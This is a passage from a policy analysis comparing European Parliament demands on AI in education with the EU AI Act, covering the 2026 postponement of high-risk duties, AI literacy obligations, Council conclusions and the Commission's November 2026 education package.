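| Scope | The whole education sector (recital R, paragraph 12), or an assessment of whether to include it (paragraph 42) | Four listed uses, with exceptions |
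| Data quality and bias | Broad training data; review of data and results for bias | Article 10: providers must use relevant and sufficiently representative data, as free of errors as possible, and look for and reduce bias |
| Human oversight | Teachers supervise all AI used with pupils; no final decision without full human supervision | Article 14: providers must design systems so that people can understand, override and stop them. Article 26: deployers must assign oversight to competent people with the training and authority for it |
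| Impact assessment | Praised as useful before public bodies buy or use AI (paragraph 26) | Article 27: public bodies, and private ones that provide public services, must assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use |
| Explanation | Public bodies must be able to explain automated decisions about individuals | Article 86: people can ask the deployer to explain the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them |
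| Biometrics | Ban on biometric identification in schools, unless the law allows it | No general ban in schools; remote identification is high-risk. Ban on inferring emotions, whatever the risk category |

The Act is stronger than the resolution on impact assessments and the right to an explanation. Paragraph 26 of the resolution only praises impact assessments, whereas Article 27 of the Act makes them compulsory for state schools that use a high-risk system. Article 86 goes further than the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions, because a pupil can ask for an explanation even if a teacher made the decision with the system's help.

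The Act's rules on human oversight are more specific than what Parliament had called for, but they cover less. Providers must enable the people overseeing a high-risk system to stay aware of their tendency to trust it too much, a danger Parliament did not mention. But this duty does not apply to AI tutors outside the high-risk category, although Parliament had wanted teachers to supervise any AI used with pupils. The Act also has no general rule against automated final grades, so pupils still depend on the GDPR for that protection.

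The Act also requires less independent checking than Parliament wanted. Parliament had called for regular independent audits, and the Internal Market Committee for testing, inspection and certification. Under Article 43, the provider of an AI system for education checks its own compliance before putting the system on the market, without an outside body. Authorities can investigate later, but a school that buys a grading system relies mainly on the provider's assurance that it treats groups of pupils fairly.

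Neither Parliament's request nor the Act would clearly have covered Ofqual's formula for setting England's exam grades in 2020. The Act's definition of AI excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people, and the formula was probably one of these.

### Listed uses or the whole sector

The argument for a list is that most educational software is not used to make important decisions about pupils. Reading aloud to a child with dyslexia or correcting a learner's pronunciation has little in common with rejecting a university applicant. If all these systems were high-risk, their providers would have to meet the same kinds of documentation and risk management requirements. Large companies could afford that more easily than small ones, which would increase the dependence on a few suppliers, which Parliament had complained about. Schools might also lose useful products that pose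 little danger. The Commission similarly defends the list as a way to avoid unnecessary burdens for most systems.

The best argument for covering the whole sector is that data on pupils is sensitive, as Parliament argued in paragraph 12. An adaptive tutor may collect more of this data in a year than a system that marks essays. Legislators chose a different criterion for the Act, the effect on a person's education and career, and left most of the protection of data to the GDPR. Under that criterion, a system can hold a detailed record of a child's mistakes and still fall outside the high-risk category.

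A list of decisions can also miss harm that no single decision causes. Suppose an AI tutor underestimates a pupil and sets exercises that are slightly too easy for three years. No single exercise affects the pupil's future, but a teacher then correctly places the pupil in the lower class based on what the pupil has learned. The tutor's part in that human decision is invisible.

This is a good reason to treat adaptive tutors as high-risk, but a weak reason to include spelling checkers and timetable software. A list can deal with the problem if it contains the right uses. Under Article 7, the Commission can add uses in the areas that Annex III already covers, without a new law, if they pose at least as much risk as those on the list. It may not need to add adaptive tutors, because it could change its reading of (b) in the final guidelines.

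## Applying the rules in schools, 2024 to 2026: postponed duties, AI literacy and teacher training

The AI Act's high-risk duties were due to start for schools and their suppliers on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus took effect six days earlier and postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including the four in education, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as toys and lifts.

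No post-2021 statement by Verheyen on AI in schools, teachers' skills or children online has turned up, though she may well have made some in Parliament's debates or the German regional press. Her committee, her political group and the Commission have published on the subject since then, but their texts are not evidence of her own views.

### The case for and against the delay

The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025. Under the proposal, the duties for Annex III systems would have begun six months after the Commission confirmed that enough standards and guidance were available, and on 2 December 2027 at the latest. According to the Commission's reasons, reproduced in a European Parliament opinion, the technical standards and the national authorities that have to enforce the Act were behind schedule, and keeping to August 2026 would have raised compliance costs disproportionately.

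This argument is strong for education, because the Act requires "sufficiently representative" data and a developer needs a standard to know what to measure. It was also still unsettled which products were high-risk, because the Commission published its draft guidelines on classification less than eleven weeks before the duties were due to begin. The maker of an adaptive tutor would have had to rely on a draft that is hard to reconcile with the wording of the law.

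But some of the duties don't depend on standards. Even without them, a developer can compare the marks a system gives to native speakers and second-language pupils, and a school can put a trained teacher in charge of a grading system. Legislators could have postponed only the technical requirements and let the schools' own duties start on time. The drawback is that schools must follow the provider's instructions for use, which may not exist until the provider has met its own duties.

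The delay may also last longer than sixteen months for many products. The Act largely exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. The Commission proposed moving the cut-off for this exemption to the new starting date. It also proposed that if one copy of a model was sold before the cut-off, the exemption would cover all later copies of that model.

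Under the old timetable, essay-marking software launched in October 2027 would have had to meet the requirements from the first day. With the later cut-off, a private school could use the software for years without its maker ever meeting them, as long as the design stayed the same. A state school would probably count as a public authority, so the 2030 deadline would apply. A pupil who was 14 in 2026 would be 18 by then and might never have had the protection at school.

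### The Culture and Education Committee's opinion of March 2026

The Culture and Education Committee opposed the postponement. On 5 March 2026 it adopted the opinion of its rapporteur, the French Socialist Emma Rafowicz, by 18 votes to 0, with 3 abstentions. Six members of Verheyen's group voted for it. Verheyen is not listed in the roll call, so she took no part in the vote, but her absence doesn't show whether she agreed with the result.

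The committee proposed deleting the new dates. It also defended the AI Act's requirement that providers register in an EU database any system they consider exempt from the high-risk category. The Commission wanted to abolish this requirement and have providers only document their reasoning and show it to the authorities on request. Because providers decide for themselves whether an exception applies, the database is one of the few places where a school or a parent could find out that a company had exempted its own product.

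Several other amendments take up concerns from the 2021 resolution. The committee wanted safeguards for teachers' autonomy and learners' data, and against dependence on one company's products. It also asked for guidance on monitoring high-risk systems in schools after their sale, with indicators of discriminatory results. This would help with bias that a teacher cannot see in a single essay.

An amendment on children's data is much less carefully drafted. It belongs to an article that allows providers to process sensitive data to detect bias, and it prohibits any other collection, processing or use of children's personal data. The committee probably meant to stop providers from reusing data they collect for bias checks. Read literally, the amendment would prevent an adaptive tutor from storing a pupil's last answer. Paragraph 44 of the 2021 resolution has a similar flaw.

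The committee did not prevent the postponement. It could only advise the Internal Market and Civil Liberties committees, which led Parliament's work on the Omnibus.

### What applies to schools until December 2027

The GDPR applies in full, including its limits on solely automated decisions. The AI Act's ban on inferring pupils' emotions has also applied since February 2025. Since August 2026, chatbot providers have had to make sure users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.

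It is unclear whether the Commission's proposal would delay the right to an explanation in Article 86. The proposal did not postpone the article itself, but the right exists only for high-risk systems, and the proposal postponed the rules that make a system high-risk. A pupil who asks a school in 2026 to explain an AI system's part in a grade has a stronger claim under the GDPR, if no person had a real say in the decision.

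A school authority that buys a grading system in 2026 can write the Act's later requirements into the contract before they take effect, for example by asking for test results for different groups of pupils. Large authorities have the bargaining power to do this, but a single school dealing with a dominant supplier usually doesn't.

### The AI literacy duty from 2022 to 2026

The AI literacy duty covers every AI system a school uses, whatever its risk category. It is therefore the part of the Act closest to Parliament's demand for trained teachers and to Verheyen's emphasis in 2020.

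Much of the wording of the AI Act's Article 4, which has applied since 2 February 2025, comes from a 2022 committee opinion that Verheyen voted for. The committee proposed an Article 4b requiring providers and users of AI systems to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. Article 4 contains nearly the same sentence, but legislators added that organisations need only do this "to their best extent".

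They also left out the parts that would have made the duty easier to apply. The committee had specified that people should learn how AI systems work, what kinds there are, and how likely and severe their harms could be. It had also specified that training would be sufficient if it helped people comply with the Act and benefit from trustworthy AI. Without these passages, a school knows that it has to do something but not how much. One school might run a term-long course and another might show its staff a one-hour video, and both could say they had done their best.

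In the Omnibus proposal, the Commission argued that a "one-size-fits-all" duty did not work and especially burdened small companies. The criticism is only partly fair, because Article 4 already requires organisations to consider their staff's knowledge and experience, the context, and the people affected by the system. The argument about small companies is also barely relevant to schools, most of which already have training days.

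The versions differ mainly in who has to act:

| Text | Who has to act | What they have to do |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 committee opinion | Providers and users; also the EU and member states | Ensure a sufficient level among staff; the EU and member states promote AI literacy more widely |
| AI Act, 2024 | Providers and deployers | Ensure a sufficient level among staff, to their best extent |
| Commission's Omnibus proposal, 2025 | Commission and member states | Encourage providers and deployers to train their staff |
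| Culture and Education Committee, March 2026 | Providers and deployers | Same as in the 2024 Act |
| Lead committees, March 2026 | Providers and deployers | Support their staff's AI literacy, with guidance from the Commission |

The last row comes from the lead committees' report of 19 March 2026, published by the European Parliament (2026). It was a position for the negotiations with the Council, not the final law. A school that needs to know its exact duty should check Article 4 in the official text of the Omnibus. Article 4 requires the school to do something for its teachers if the duty lies with deployers, but not if it lies with the Commission and the governments.

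None of these versions requires the company behind a lesson-planning chatbot to train the teachers who use it. Its literacy duty covers only its own staff and people who work on its behalf. The responsible deployer is the school or the authority that runs it, depending on how the country organises its schools. If a teacher uses a private account without the school's knowledge, it is unclear who the deployer is, since a deployer is someone who uses a system under their own authority. Member states decide what future teachers learn about AI at university.

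From December 2027, schools will also need trained people to oversee grading software and other high-risk systems. A weaker Article 4 would therefore matter most for chatbots and for adaptive tutors outside the high-risk category, because no other rule in the Act requires teachers to be trained to use them.

### What education ministers asked for in May 2026

On 11 May 2026, EU education ministers approved the Council's conclusions on teachers in the age of AI, *Schlussfolgerungen des Rates zu Lehrkräften im Zeitalter der künstlichen Intelligenz (KI)*. Council conclusions are non-binding political statements, but their political weight differs from that of a Parliament resolution because the ministers who approved them also run or supervise the school systems.

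The Council of the EU's press release *AI in education* (2026) calls this the first discussion of AI and teaching in education policy. That can only be true of the Council's own work, because Parliament had devoted twenty paragraphs to AI in education five years earlier.

The ministers repeat much of what Parliament wanted. They say AI tools must support teachers and must not replace or isolate them. Teachers should help to choose, evaluate and, where appropriate, design the tools, a position close to paragraph 4 of Verheyen's 2020 draft. The ministers also warn of bias that leads to discrimination and of dependence on technology from outside Europe, and they want guidance on data protection.

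The Council of the EU is more cautious about training than Parliament, which had wanted it for every teacher. The Council invites member states to include AI literacy in initial training, the first years in the job and later courses, but only "where appropriate". It recognises that investment in teachers is essential but doesn't specify a sum or a deadline.

The conclusions contain no equivalent of Parliament's demand for full human supervision of final grades. The ministers mention professional judgment and list human oversight among their concerns, but they leave each country to decide how much of a grade a machine may determine. They do not mention parental consent or biometric identification.

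The ministers also warn that reliance on generative AI can gradually weaken critical thinking and the skills pupils need to learn. Parliament had hardly considered this problem in 2021, before chatbots became common. It had worried mostly about what AI systems would do to pupils, such as grading or watching them. Rules on grading and surveillance do not address a pupil's use of a chatbot to write every essay.

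### The Commission's package of November 2026

On 5 November 2026, the Commission presented a wider package on education and skills. According to Xinhua's *EU unveils education package to tackle declining skills, teacher shortages* (2026), an EU analysis of the PISA 2025 tests found that 33.9% of 15-year-olds in the EU underachieve in mathematics and 31.3% in reading.

The best-known measure is a certificate in AI literacy. Euronews' *EU plant ein KI-Kompetenz-Zertifikat für 15-jährige Schüler ab 2027* (2026) reports that it is for 15-year-olds and that the pilot will start in the 2027/28 school year. News.at's *EU-Kommission plant freiwilligen KI-Führerschein für Schüler* (2026) reports that the certificate is voluntary. This fits the division of powers that Verheyen defended in 2020.

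The certificate will draw on a framework that the EU and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, launched in June 2026. The European Commission's *Building AI literacy for the future* (2026) describes the framework as a guide for primary and secondary schools, with practical ideas for lessons. The certificate fits Parliament's 2021 request for wider AI literacy. But Parliament also wanted special help for children in precarious situations, and a voluntary certificate will probably reach schools with confident teachers first.

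A second measure addresses the dependence on a few large companies that Parliament had complained about. Eight member states initiated a consortium to provide European AI tools for schools, according to News.at's *EU-Kommission will KI-Infrastruktur in Schulen ausbauen* (2026). EUbusiness' *EU education and skills package to tackle declining basic skills* (2026) reports that the consortium is also meant to enable secure data exchange between educational institutions and help European education companies sell across borders. Parliament had called for investment in European IT companies, and the consortium is a more concrete answer than competition rules alone. A European supplier can still collect too much data or lock a school in, so the benefit for pupils will depend on the contracts and on how easily schools can switch suppliers.

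The Commission proposed a Council recommendation, the EU Teachers Agenda, that calls for better initial and continuing training for teachers and stresses that they should have a say in how schools use AI. Even if the Council adopts it, it will not create any duties, because Council recommendations are non-binding (The Brussels Times, *EU unveils sweeping reforms as student skills and teacher numbers decline*, 2026).

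In 2021, Verheyen asked for EU and national funds to train all European teachers. The EU's own support is narrower. From 2027, its revamped Teacher Academies will focus on new teachers and school leaders. A new network of advisory services, including thirty EU-funded regional ones, will help schools prepare for AI, among other tasks. Most teachers are neither new nor school leaders, so their training will still depend mainly on national budgets.

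### Do the benefits depend on how teachers use AI?

All these training plans are based on an idea Verheyen expressed in 2020, that the benefit of AI depends on how teachers use it. *Artificial Intelligence in Classrooms* (2026), a study for the Culture and Education Committee, likewise calls the teacher's role central and training an urgent priority.

The European Commission's *Friend or foe?* (2026) reports that students learn more when they use generative AI to extend their own understanding, and can learn less when they copy its answers. It cites experiments and says that PISA 2025 confirms the result. However, PISA is a survey, and stronger students may be more likely to use AI well. The finding is also about how students use AI. A good teacher may be able to change that, but this needs separate evidence.

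Researchers could test Verheyen's claim directly by giving every class the same AI tutor and training a random half of the teachers to use it. If the trained teachers' pupils learned more, that would support her claim and the case for spending on training. If they did not, schools might benefit more from spending the money on better software or more teachers.
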